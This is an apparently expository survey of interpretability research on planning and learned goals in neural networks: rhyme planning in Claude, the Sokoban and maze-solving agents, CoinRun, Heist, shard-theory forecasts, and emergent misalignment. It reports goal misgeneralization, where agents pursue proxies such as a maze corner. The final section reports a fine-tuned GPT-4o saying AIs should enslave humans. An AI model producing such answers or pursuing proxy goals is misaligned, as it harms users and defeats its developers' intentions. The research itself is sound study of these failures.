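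*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion about the Qwen-3 models. In the larger ones, with 8 to 14 billion weights, suppressing the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthening those for another changed the rhyme. To test for backward planning, the researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme in this way, took the middle of the line it wrote, and gave those words back to it without steering. The model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The paper finds no strong backward planning, since the words in the middle did not determine the ending.

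That test is hard to pass. Without steering, the original first line again pushes the model toward the original rhyme, and many half-finished lines could end in either word. A model might choose words that suit its planned ending without ruling out all other endings. The two papers may therefore differ less over what the models do than over how strongly the middle of a line should point to its end.

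*Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a position as a causally active planning site only if replacing the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme redirects the output. It isn't enough that a probe can decode the coming rhyme at that position. Lindsey and colleagues' edits at the line break come close to this test.

Lindsey and colleagues' experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku overturn the claim that a language model writing rhymes works out nothing beyond the next word. It is less certain that next-word training is responsible. Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, and the rhyme experiments don't compare Haiku with a version trained only to predict text.

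### Whether the plans serve an objective

An agent can plan without having a stable objective, one it would still pursue in situations unlike those in its training. Taufeeque and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that the Sokoban agent has a learned objective of its own, and that it shows that mesa-optimisers exist. They interpret the path activations as a value function, an internal measure of how good an action is. Targets strengthen these activations and obstacles weaken them. The measure ignores the training reward's penalty for each step, which is a harmless difference.

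This goes further than the evidence for planning. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search that scores plans by an objective the network explicitly represents. The agent has channels that mark the targets, and its paths grow towards them. But the strength of a path represents both the plan and its score, and speed of growth partly takes the place of an objective. Someone could reasonably call the objective implicit in the process, as with the transformers that appear to run gradient descent.

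The case supports Turner's point that reward can shape a network without appearing in it as a goal. Training uses the network's estimate of future reward, which Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably produces by counting the active squares in its planned paths. If so, the network estimates reward from a plan it has already made and doesn't use that estimate to choose the plan.

Some evidence suggests that the agent has an aim that outlasts any one plan. In the 2024 experiments, when the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the agent, it usually formed a better one and followed it. However, the targets were still on the board, and they restart the growth of paths at every step. The agent would therefore recover whether it aimed to solve the puzzle or just built paths to anything that looks like a target.

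To separate those possibilities, researchers would need levels where the squares that look like targets aren't the ones that earn reward. In the Sokoban experiments, the same squares always did both. The chess puzzles have the same limitation, since the best move in each is also the move that Leela's training favoured.

In the rhyme experiments, Claude wrote a fluent line leading to "green" even though the word broke the couplet's rhyme. Finding the mechanism that steers a line towards its ending therefore doesn't show what would make the model choose that ending. The claim that planning serves a stable objective is untested in all three networks.

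## How a maze-solving agent represents what it heads for

The Sokoban and chess experiments couldn't distinguish between a network's possible aims. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on game levels where two possible aims coincide, then tested them on levels where they don't. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea for this task to Hubinger in 2019.

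### Cheese near one corner

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze-solving networks that differed in where the cheese could appear during training. For the first network it was always in the top-right corner, for the second it was anywhere in the top-right 2×2 squares, and so on up to 15×15. The first network learned to go to the corner and ignored cheese anywhere else. Widening the region made the networks more likely to find cheese in other places, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

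Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the network trained with the 5×5 region. It has 3.5 million weights, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. At every step it receives the whole maze as a 64×64-pixel image and chooses one of four directions or stays put. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. During 200 million steps of training on 100,000 mazes, the agent earned a reward only when it reached the cheese, which also ended the episode.

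When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. In a few mazes it ends up somewhere else. Mini and colleagues focused on mazes with a "decision square", where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner split. In about 5,200 such mazes with the cheese outside its usual region, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and more often when the cheese was close.

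### Eleven channels that mark the cheese

The maze network's channels, like the Sokoban network's, are grids that keep the layout of the picture, because a convolutional layer computes each activation from a small patch of the layer below. Halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. The maze picture covers 25×25 squares, so each activation corresponds to an area of about two and a half squares.

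In a blog post also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) report that Grietzer looked through these channels and found that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive values moved with it. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less inclined to go for the cheese, with no other visible effect. The group found ten more channels of this kind by eye.

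If these channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, replacing their activations with those from another maze should not change the agent's behavior as long as the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues tested this by activation patching in 200 mazes and recorded whether the most likely step at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of mazes when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's location, but also something else about the maze.

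The patched mouse treated the new location much as it treats real cheese. It went there if the location was near the usual corner, but if the location was at the bottom right, the mouse mostly ignored it and went to the top right.

The earlier blog post used a different measure, which gave weaker results. The group patched the channels in 30 mazes and averaged the change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square.

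| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

For the cheese channels, about 70% of the effect remained even when the cheese was in the same place. Turner thought these figures somewhat weaker than he would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese. This is partly due to the measure. In a maze without loops, two targets lie in the same direction from every square that isn't on the route between them, so even a complete change of target would leave many of the mouse's steps unchanged. This can explain why all the changes are small, but not why the two figures for the cheese channels are so close together. The group also suspects that it picked channels with unusually large effects, which would raise both figures. The comparison with the other channels did come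 out as expected, since moving the cheese made no clear difference to them.

### Redirecting the mouse by changing one number

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and let the network finish its computation as usual. The mouse often, but not always, ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to this activation. The group had chosen the value 5.5 by trying different strengths on one maze.

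To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the maze and tried to steer the mouse to each open square in turn. Suppose the direct route to a square has four steps, which the mouse would take with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 0.32 that it walks straight there. Longer routes would get lower products because they have more steps, so the researchers took the fourth root, about 0.75. This is the geometric mean of the step probabilities, which they call the normalised path probability.

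In 13×13 mazes, the agent's average per-step probability of following the route to the target was 0.647 when the researchers edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. They describe this as a slight improvement, but the difference compounds with each step. Over a ten-step route, it raises the chance of walking straight to the target from 1.3% to 2.6%.

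Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms outside the eleven channels for finding cheese. That is likely, but the edits may also have been poor copies of the pattern that real cheese produces inside those channels. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach by any method, but the edits made the mouse more likely to reach squares at any distance from it.

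The eleven channels don't all affect the mouse in the same way. Editing channel 88 had nearly the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. The group found that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently, and wrote in the blog post that they didn't yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses these channels. A channel like 55 might be part of a goal, or it might just record where the cheese is.

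### Subtracting the cheese

The group made their first successful edit without choosing any channels. They ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without. The difference between the two sets of activations halfway through the network is that maze's "cheese vector", a list of 32,768 numbers. They subtracted it from the activations there at every step, wherever the mouse was.

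Suppose a layer has only two activations. At the starting square they are (3, 2) with the cheese and (1, 2) without it, so the cheese vector is (2, 0). Subtracting it at the starting square gives (1, 2), and the network behaves as if there were no cheese. This follows trivially from how the vector was defined. But suppose a few steps later the activations are (4, 5), and without the cheese they would have been (1, 4). Subtracting the vector now gives (2, 5), which matches neither case. The network may never have produced that combination before, and the later layers may not turn it into sensible steps.

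In the real network, subtracting the cheese vector across 100 mazes made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, and it typically went towards the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made its movements somewhat incoherent, so merely disturbing the activations doesn't explain the effect.

Adding the cheese vector instead of subtracting it did almost nothing, and a vector from one maze usually had no effect in another. To explain both results, Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector removes the signal for cheese at one particular place. Adding it would then do nothing because the network already detects the cheese, and the vector would transfer only between mazes where the cheese is in about the same place. The prediction about transfer was right. A vector that had failed in one maze worked in another where the cheese was on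 the same square as in the vector's original maze, and Mini and colleagues report that transfer works when the cheese is within about two squares of its original position.

Subtracting the vector often has exactly the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. In a few mazes the mouse behaves differently under the two changes, so Grietzer's explanation is only approximately right. If it is even roughly right, the edit mostly changes what the network detects, rather than what makes the mouse go towards cheese it detects.

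Turner later tried the technique on Langosco and colleagues' other maze networks. It worked on those that sometimes detour to reach cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the network trained with the 2×2 region, which rarely does. Turner couldn't test the technique on the network trained with cheese only in the corner, because cheese elsewhere doesn't affect where that network goes.

### Adding the corner

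Grietzer had also noticed that the mouse is more attracted to the top right when the maze has a path leading all the way into that corner. Turner used this to compute a "top-right vector" by subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the same maze with such a path added. The mouse was at the start and the cheese was unchanged in both.

Adding this vector at every step drew the mouse to the corner, even in mazes where it would normally have stopped well short. Also subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once, which surprised Mini and colleagues because training had never exposed the network to either change. The corner vector had a weaker effect in small mazes, and multiplying it by 20 made the mouse move down and left instead.

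Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner writes that he doesn't know why. Mini and colleagues hypothesise that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that the vector raises this priority.

A simpler possibility is that the vector marks an open path at a particular place in the picture, much as the cheese vector marks cheese. One of Turner's transfer experiments fits this. A top-right vector usually worked in other mazes, but when he took one from a 3×3 maze and added it in a much larger one, the mouse went to the middle. Small mazes sit in the centre of the picture with walls all around them, so the top-right corner of a 3×3 maze is at the same place in the picture as the middle of a large maze. If the vector had raised the priority of the top right, the mouse should have gone to that corner. One example isn't enough to settle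 this.

### From a marked place to a step

The channels and vectors don't show how the maze network turns a mark on the grid into a move. Taufeeque and colleagues could follow a path in the Sokoban network as it grew from square to square, but Mini and colleagues didn't trace anything comparable in the maze network.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) started with the last convolutional layer, where many channels seem to correspond to directions. Channel 121 tends to be high when the mouse has to go up to reach the cheese, and channel 73 when it has to go right. When the cheese was in its usual region and channel 121 was high, the mouse went up, which was almost always the way to the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere and the channel was high, the mouse still went up 95% of the time, but this usually took it away from the cheese. In those mazes, the direction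 channels often pointed along the route to the top-right corner.

The author then changed the values of channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% without the change. This shows that the channel affects where the mouse goes, but it is weaker evidence that the channel causes the mouse's mistakes. Because the cheese was always at the bottom right, anything that made the mouse less likely to go up might have helped.

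In another test, setting 16 of the channels that looked most important in this layer to zero changed many of the mouse's steps, but it would still have reached the cheese. As with the channels halfway through the network, much of the information seems to be spread more widely. The post proposes that many components each push the mouse in a direction, and it goes where the combined push is strongest. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiments don't explain why some of those components respond to the route to the corner.

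### What the CoinRun agent detects

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already found location-marking features in an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the end of the level. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, they found some combinations of channels that responded to coins, others that responded to enemies or the edges of platforms, and others that responded to buzzsaws, which the character has to avoid.

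They tested two of these features by editing the weights so that the agent would no longer detect the corresponding object. The original agent failed 0.37% of levels by hitting a buzzsaw. After the buzzsaw edit, that rose to 12.76%, with no measurable change in failures from other causes. After a similar edit for enemies moving left, failures caused by those enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%.

The buzzsaw edit was only partly successful. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edited agent must still have had some way to detect them. Similarly, in the maze, real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit did. In both networks, researchers found a feature that had a clear meaning and affected behaviour, but it wasn't the only feature producing that effect.

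Hilton and colleagues also proposed the "diversity hypothesis", which says that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data vary enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun's levels vary in how objects are arranged, and the interpretable features detected objects. When the training levels vary little, a network can do well by memorising them, without learning features that work in new levels.

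To test this, they varied the number of training levels and trained two networks at each number. Two researchers, who weren't told the number of levels, then judged how many of eight features in each network made sense. The table gives averages across both networks and, for the features, across both judges as well.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
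| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so training performance doesn't distinguish them. The judgements of interpretability were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis "highly unproven".

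Varied layouts may help a network develop a feature for coins, but they don't ensure that the agent will head for a coin unless the coin's position varies too. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on CoinRun, using many different layouts but always putting the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

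A feature's effect on an agent's estimate of its future reward isn't good evidence of what the agent heads for. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the network that estimates reward and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies for the coin. A feature that responds to coins could therefore raise the estimate without making the agent head for them.

### Several targets in one network

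The maze contains only one target, which may be why Mini and colleagues could find channels devoted to it. More recently, a master's student at the University of Cape Town studied a network trained on Heist, a maze game with several targets. The agent has to collect up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), each of which opens a lock, before it can reach a gem. Only one of these is the right target at any moment, so one might expect the network to have a separate set of channels for each.

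The student instead found that the same channels responded to all the targets, but at different strengths. In one test, the agent walked along a corridor four times, with a different target at the end each time. A channel's average activation rose and fell in almost the same way on every run, but its level depended on the target. The correlations between these curves averaged 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in another. The maze and the agent's steps were identical in all four runs, which would make the curves similar anyway, so the differences in level are more informative.

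These differences suggested that raising or lowering all of a layer's activations might change the target. To test this, the student used a maze with no locks, where the agent could go straight to any of the four. Without intervention, it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it go to the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time.

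The proposed explanation is that strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and rise towards zero as it collects things. In one example, a channel's average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 later. Raising all the activations would then imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. The explanation doesn't cover why lowering them leads the agent to the red key.

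A second experiment gives better support. The student set activations to zero in every arm of the maze except one, and the agent always went to the remaining arm. Zero is within the normal range for these activations, unlike many of the values used in other edits. When the student moved the targets around, the agent still avoided the arms with zeroed activations, whichever target was in them. These activations therefore seem to mark places worth visiting rather than particular objects.

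A network could still have a separate signal for each key, with several signals sharing a channel. Sparse autoencoders often separate such signals by rewriting a layer's activations as a larger number of features, few of them active at once. The student trained sparse autoencoders on the network, but each feature again responded to several targets.

The number of targets may not explain the difference from the cheese channels, because the Heist network also had five convolutional layers instead of 15 and trained on unlimited levels instead of 100,000. Most of the results come from a single network at one point in its training, and the details of individual channels changed as training went on.

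## What the maze agent showed about predictions of learned goals

The maze network is one of the few networks whose goals people publicly predicted before seeing the results. Turner, posting as TurnTrout, described in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* how Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, and asked readers for probabilities on a long list of claims. His group had already finished its first round of experiments, and its members had privately recorded predictions along the way.

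### The forecasts

One question was how readers would divide 100% between three accounts of the network, and four readers gave numbers. The network might have a single mesa-objective that it plans over "in some reasonable sense", several contextually activated goals, as shard theory predicts, or something weirder than either.

| Reader | Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder |
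|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 15% | 5% |

A fifth reader gave no numbers but thought a single objective would be surprising. Five volunteers can't represent expert opinion, but they all read the same description of the training and reached very different conclusions.

Some of the disagreement was about words. Reader A expected the network to learn several algorithms at once, including one for reaching the top-right corner and another that takes over near the cheese. A shard theorist could call those contextual goals, but A put 99% on something weirder. Reader D put 80% on a single objective, but also put 85% on the group concluding that the network combined one sub-policy for cheese with another for the corner. D may have thought that two sub-policies can serve one objective, or may have expected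 the group to draw the wrong conclusion.

Other questions that separated the theories are easier to check. One was whether straight-line distance to the cheese would affect the mouse's choice once the analysis accounted for the other distances. Another was whether researchers could change the mouse's target without damaging its ability to solve mazes. A third was how often the mouse's most likely action would also be the best one by the network's own estimate of future reward. A gave an 85% probability that the two would match in at least 75% of cases where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, and B gave 20%.

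### Questions that nobody scored

The group didn't score most of these forecasts. In the comments on the blog post by Mini and colleagues, a group member said the group had no answers to some of the questions and had included some so that readers couldn't guess its findings. The post lists the comparison with the reward estimate as work still to be released.

The experiments that redirected the mouse nearly settled one prediction. Readers had put the probability between 1% and 40% that hand-editing at most 0.01% of the activations could easily send the mouse to a range of places in at least three quarters of mazes. Editing just one of the 32,768 activations, or about 0.003%, often worked. But Mini and colleagues measured the average probability of each step, not the share of mazes in which the edit succeeded. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, a group member guessed that editing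 about eleven activations would send the mouse to the top left 50% of the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time, but added that nobody had run the statistics.

Turner had a hunch that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse, and he tried it before writing down a probability. The result is still good evidence about the network, but it doesn't count as a recorded success for any theory. He published some forecasts about editing activations in general, such as a 60% chance that the technique could quickly change a language model's values. These concern a research tool, so they don't test any theory of what training produces.

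TurnTrout promised to reveal the group's own answers in a retrospective, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. None of the posts the forum lists as linking to the request is a retrospective.

Scoring the three-way question would have been hard anyway, because nobody had specified what would count as a reasonable sense of planning. The group had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal. At first they dismissed mazes where the mouse ended up somewhere else as exceptions, but they later decided that its goals were richer than those two. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes mazes that ended this way as very rare. Someone who had bet on several goals and someone who had bet on something weirder could both claim to have been right.

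One reader suggested that forecasters record what they would expect if an assumption held and what they would expect if it failed. Otherwise, a forecaster who turns out to be wrong can blame whichever assumption is easiest to give up.

### Predicting whether the mouse goes for the cheese

The group did test the questions about distance, using logistic regression. This method multiplies each distance by a coefficient, adds the results and a constant to get a total z, and converts z into the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A negative coefficient means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when that distance is larger.

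After the blog post's first analysis, Grietzer, who posts as Peli, did a more careful one using 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

| | First analysis | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | −2.786 | −1.405 |
| Decision square to cheese, along the path | −1.084 | −0.577 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | −0.516 |
| Decision square to top-right 5×5 region, straight line | +1.326 | left out |
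| Accuracy of the regression | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy of always predicting "cheese" | 69.1% | 71.4% |

The follow-up regression makes over a third fewer errors than always predicting "cheese" would. Perfect accuracy isn't possible because the mouse picks its steps at random according to the network's probabilities.

Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the network pursues goals that depend on context. The result does show that the mouse's choice depends on the layout of the maze. But a single complicated rule could produce the same pattern, so the accuracy figure alone doesn't show how many goals the network has.

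### Why straight-line distance matters

People often assume that a trained agent values future reward less the longer it has to wait. Suppose the cheese is worth 10 and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.99. Cheese eight steps away is then worth 10 × 0.99⁸, or about 9.23. The formula depends only on the number of steps, so the value is the same whether the mouse follows a straight corridor or goes three squares up, two across and three down, ending just two squares from where it started.

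An agent that valued only the cheese would never choose the corner over it, since even distant cheese is worth more than nothing. The corner could have a fixed value too, but the agent would also discount that value only by the number of steps. If straight-line distance still affects the agent's choices when path length is fixed, this simple account is wrong.

Shard theory gives a reason to expect such an effect. In training, when the mouse moved specifically towards the cheese, the cheese was nearly always close to the mouse in the picture and close to the corner. Similar-looking situations should therefore activate cheese-seeking more strongly. Turner had proposed this test before the project began but hadn't published a forecast.

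However, one can also derive the prediction from the network's architecture. The fifth reader, who gave no numbers on the three accounts, expected straight-line distance, but not path distance, to matter, and thought a convolutional network would most easily learn a rule for going to nearby cheese. That reader had already talked to the group about its results, so this isn't an independent forecast. But the reasoning doesn't depend on shard theory, so the effect is better evidence against simple discounting than for shard theory.

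The effect is also small. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. A standard measure of the problem is

1/(1 − r²) = 1/(1 − 0.886²) ≈ 4.65,

where r is the correlation. This means that the variance of each coefficient is more than four times what it would be if the distances were unrelated. Statisticians often treat values above 4 as a warning, and a reader, Dan Braun, had pointed out that even the signs might be misleading.

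Peli therefore repeated the regression on 200 random selections of variables. The coefficients for both distances to the cheese were negative every time. Leaving out either distance lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, or about 26 to 37 of the 5,239 mazes. But in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance made no difference. He calls the evidence for this effect weak, and Turner wished the first post hadn't made it a headline result.

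Mini and colleagues are more confident in their later paper, and report that their behavioural findings mostly held in over a dozen networks trained with the cheese placed in other regions. A small real effect seems more likely than not.

The evidence for the other two distances is stronger. A noisy agent could reach the cheese less often on a longer path simply because it has more chances to go wrong. A mouse that has a 95% chance of taking each step correctly reaches cheese five steps away 77% of the time, and cheese fifteen steps away 46% of the time. To rule this explanation out, the group edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path without changing any straight-line distance, and measured only how likely the agent was to take the first step towards the cheese. Lengthening the path still made that step less likely.

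The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. Without that variable, the follow-up regression's accuracy fell to 75.9%. In one maze the mouse took a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it didn't take a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

### The coefficient with the wrong sign

The group had expected the mouse to be more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was close to the top-right region, because this resembles training. The first analysis showed the opposite. Reader C had given the expected direction only a 40% chance.

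Another reader thought the result was natural. A distant corner takes more effort to reach, so the cheese becomes more attractive by comparison. An agent with two goals would behave this way if it valued each goal less the longer it took to reach.

Peli concluded that the coefficient was a statistical artefact. On its own, this distance predicted the mouse's choice slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". Adding almost any fourth distance to the other three improved accuracy, but the added distance's coefficient often had the opposite sign from the one it had alone, and the gains from adding several distances were not additive. The coefficient is therefore poor evidence for either theory.

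### Turner's argument against selection for reward

In a comment on the blog post by Mini and colleagues, Turner used the mouse's behaviour to argue against a common view of reinforcement learning. In this view, training selects for reward above all, and other influences on a network, such as its architecture, only affect which of the highest-reward policies it learns.

His first premise is that such strong selection would produce a goal that maximises reward in training. His second is that going to the corner wouldn't maximise reward, because the cheese could be anywhere in the 5×5 region and a mouse that walked to the corner and stopped would often miss it. Going to the cheese would maximise reward, so strong selection should produce a mouse that always does that. His third premise is that the actual mouse often ignores the cheese and heads for the corner. He concludes that the extremely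 confident versions of the picture are false.

The argument wouldn't work for the network that Langosco and colleagues trained with cheese only in the corner square, because both goals earn full reward there. In the 5×5 case, the argument depends on whether training selects goals or whole policies. A mouse that headed for the top right and turned towards any cheese it came near would collect almost all the cheese in training. The real network did reach the cheese in nearly every training episode. Selection for reward, however strong, couldn't have eliminated such a policy, because the policy fails only in mazes that training didn't include.

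Turner would reply that this policy contains two goals, and that one of them doesn't maximise reward by itself. That is a good objection to the view that training produces one simple goal, but it has less force against the narrower claim that training selects policies that earn a lot of reward.

A reader asked whether anybody holds the view that Turner attacked. A network that memorised the training data would earn full reward, so the reader argued that if reward came before everything else, training would almost always produce memorisation. The reader had hardly seen anyone predict that. The refuted view is therefore extreme. The mouse is still a useful counterexample for people who talk as if reward alone determined what a network learns, but it doesn't show how strongly training selects for reward.

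### Could one objective explain the behaviour?

Peli describes a utility function that might explain the two stronger effects. In it, the agent gets some value every turn, with more value the closer it is to the corner and a fixed bonus when it shares a square with the cheese. The agent discounts future value and doesn't account for the game ending when it reaches the cheese.

Such an agent would pick up the cheese as a detour on its way to the corner. It would lose little by making a detour near the corner, because it would still collect high values each turn. A detour far from the corner would delay those values, and a longer detour would delay them more. This matches the direction of both effects without requiring a separate cheese goal that switches on and off.

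The group doubted that a function like this would predict the mouse's choices well, but thought it deserved a fair test. They suspected that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze, which a fixed utility function wouldn't allow. The regressions can't show this because they use data from only one square in each maze. A test would need to compare the mouse's preferred steps from many squares in the same maze and check whether any fixed set of values explains them all.

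Someone who has already seen the behaviour can nearly always construct a utility function that fits it. The function becomes a rival prediction only if its author specifies it before applying it to new mazes.

### A motive or a belief?

Mini and colleagues wrote that they had perhaps found part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivations" in channel 55, which marks where the cheese is. A reader asked why they didn't call it a belief about the cheese's location. Moving the cheese should change the agent's beliefs rather than its motivations.

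Grietzer answered that several channels mark the cheese, and that each seems to start a slightly different computation that leads to cheese-seeking under different conditions. Turner answered that by "motivation" he meant whatever part of the network attracts the mouse to a target that coincides with the cheese when cheese is present. By that definition, changing the network's representation of the cheese's location would count as changing the mouse's motivation. He also expected every motive to consist of simple operations that don't look like motives on their own.

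The reader agreed with this last point but kept the distinction, arguing that changing a belief won't reliably produce a chosen kind of behaviour in a clever agent with complicated plans. For instance, someone who wants to put red balls in a blue basket will go to the wrong place if misled about where the basket is, but will still want to put the balls in it. The reader thought some other part of the agent may set what it wants, and would reserve the word "values" for that part. Turner agreed about controlling behaviour, but said he was more interested in how motives are structured.

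The evidence fits "belief" better. Subtracting the cheese vector often made the mouse act roughly as if there were no cheese, although the match was exact only in some mazes. Grietzer's point that the channels have different effects doesn't settle this, since different computations could use the same information about location. Reader A had drawn the distinction before seeing the results. A put the probability of finding activations that steer the mouse in a readable way at about 99% if detecting the cheese in early layers counted, but only 15% if the activations had to be close to the network's output.

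To test whether a channel holds a belief about where the cheese is or a motive to approach it, researchers could train an agent to seek cheese in some mazes and avoid it in others. For example, it might earn reward for reaching cheese in mazes with grey walls and lose reward for touching it in mazes with red walls. Researchers would then find a channel that marks the cheese's location and move the mark. The agent should approach the marked place in grey mazes and avoid it in red ones if the channel holds a belief, but approach it in both if the channel holds a motive. This test wouldn't work on the original network because its training never gave it a reason to avoid cheese.

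Another reader suggested a less demanding experiment, which is to repeat the cheese subtraction at every layer of the existing network. Subtraction at the input erases the cheese from the picture. The reader expected subtraction to keep working in the layers that decode the picture and to stop where the network begins planning its moves.

### What the network's insides settled

The mouse's behaviour was enough to reject the claim that the network had learned one simple goal. The mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and ignored it in others, so it couldn't have been aiming only for the cheese or only for the corner. Turner's argument about reward also rests on behaviour alone.

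Internal evidence confirms the narrower prediction that some influences on the agent's decisions would be easy to read and edit. Changing channel 55 redirects the mouse, whatever one calls the information in that channel.

Both behavioural and internal evidence support the claim that the agent has several contextual goals, but the internal evidence is incomplete. Researchers found channels that track the cheese and showed that they affect behaviour. They haven't found comparable channels for the corner, or traced how a pull towards one overcomes a pull towards the other. When they patched the cheese channels to represent cheese at the bottom right, the mouse mostly ignored it, so the effect of context must come at least partly from outside those channels. Shard theory predicted the agent's behaviour fairly well, but its account of the mechanism remains untested.

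The rival claim that the network plans over one complicated objective is also untested, because the experiments didn't check for search. Turner thinks a deep convolutional network is badly suited to searching, which is plausible, but he is predicting this from the architecture. The Sokoban agent does plan using similar local operations, though it can repeat them over many steps and the maze network can't.

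### Bets on stronger agents

In the comments on Peli's analysis, a reader argued that the network was too weak to reveal much about more capable agents. The reader predicted that as agents improve, describing them as pursuing consequences will become simpler and more accurate than describing them as collections of shards. Turner offered to bet against this and replied that the network was already at least four times larger than the task required, since a version with a quarter of the channels also learned to reach the cheese every time in training.

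They discussed a test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains the agent on that model's internal state. The reader would bet at even odds that an agent trained this way on the same mazes would find the cheese more than 90% of the time when the cheese could be anywhere, and gave about a one in five chance that it would find the cheese more than 99% of the time. Turner would be somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second. Both thought that subtracting a cheese vector would probably still work. The reader offered a small bounty for running the experiment, but the exchange ended without agreed odds or a result.

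Even a score above 99% wouldn't show which theory is right. An agent with separate mechanisms for cheese and corner could find the cheese every time if the cheese mechanism always overrode the other. Researchers would still have to look inside the agent, or find mazes where the two theories predict different behavior.

The reader also predicted that slight changes to the training would produce a mouse that simply seeks cheese. Turner doubted this for many such changes, because even the network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region sometimes went to the corner. But he thought one of the reader's proposals had a good chance of getting close. It would still use 25 possible cheese squares but scatter them across the maze, so that heading for the top right would no longer help the mouse find the cheese.

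## Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning of language models

Unlike the maze agents, which were trained once, language models usually go through several stages of training. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. The natural prediction is that examples of one fault will teach the model only that fault. A model fine-tuned on programs with security holes would then write insecure programs but answer questions about dinner parties as before.

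### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In February 2025, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues reported that this prediction fails. Evans (2025), the study's senior author, describes the training data in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. In each example, a user who seems to be a novice asks for simple Python code, and the answer contains a security vulnerability without any warning. The group fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 such examples and then asked it open questions unrelated to code. When they asked for its thoughts on humans and AI, one answer was that AIs should enslave humans. When they asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

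Evans said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the group had selected because they showed the effect, and 6% of the time on a larger set fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave practically no such answers in thousands of samples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the openly available Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

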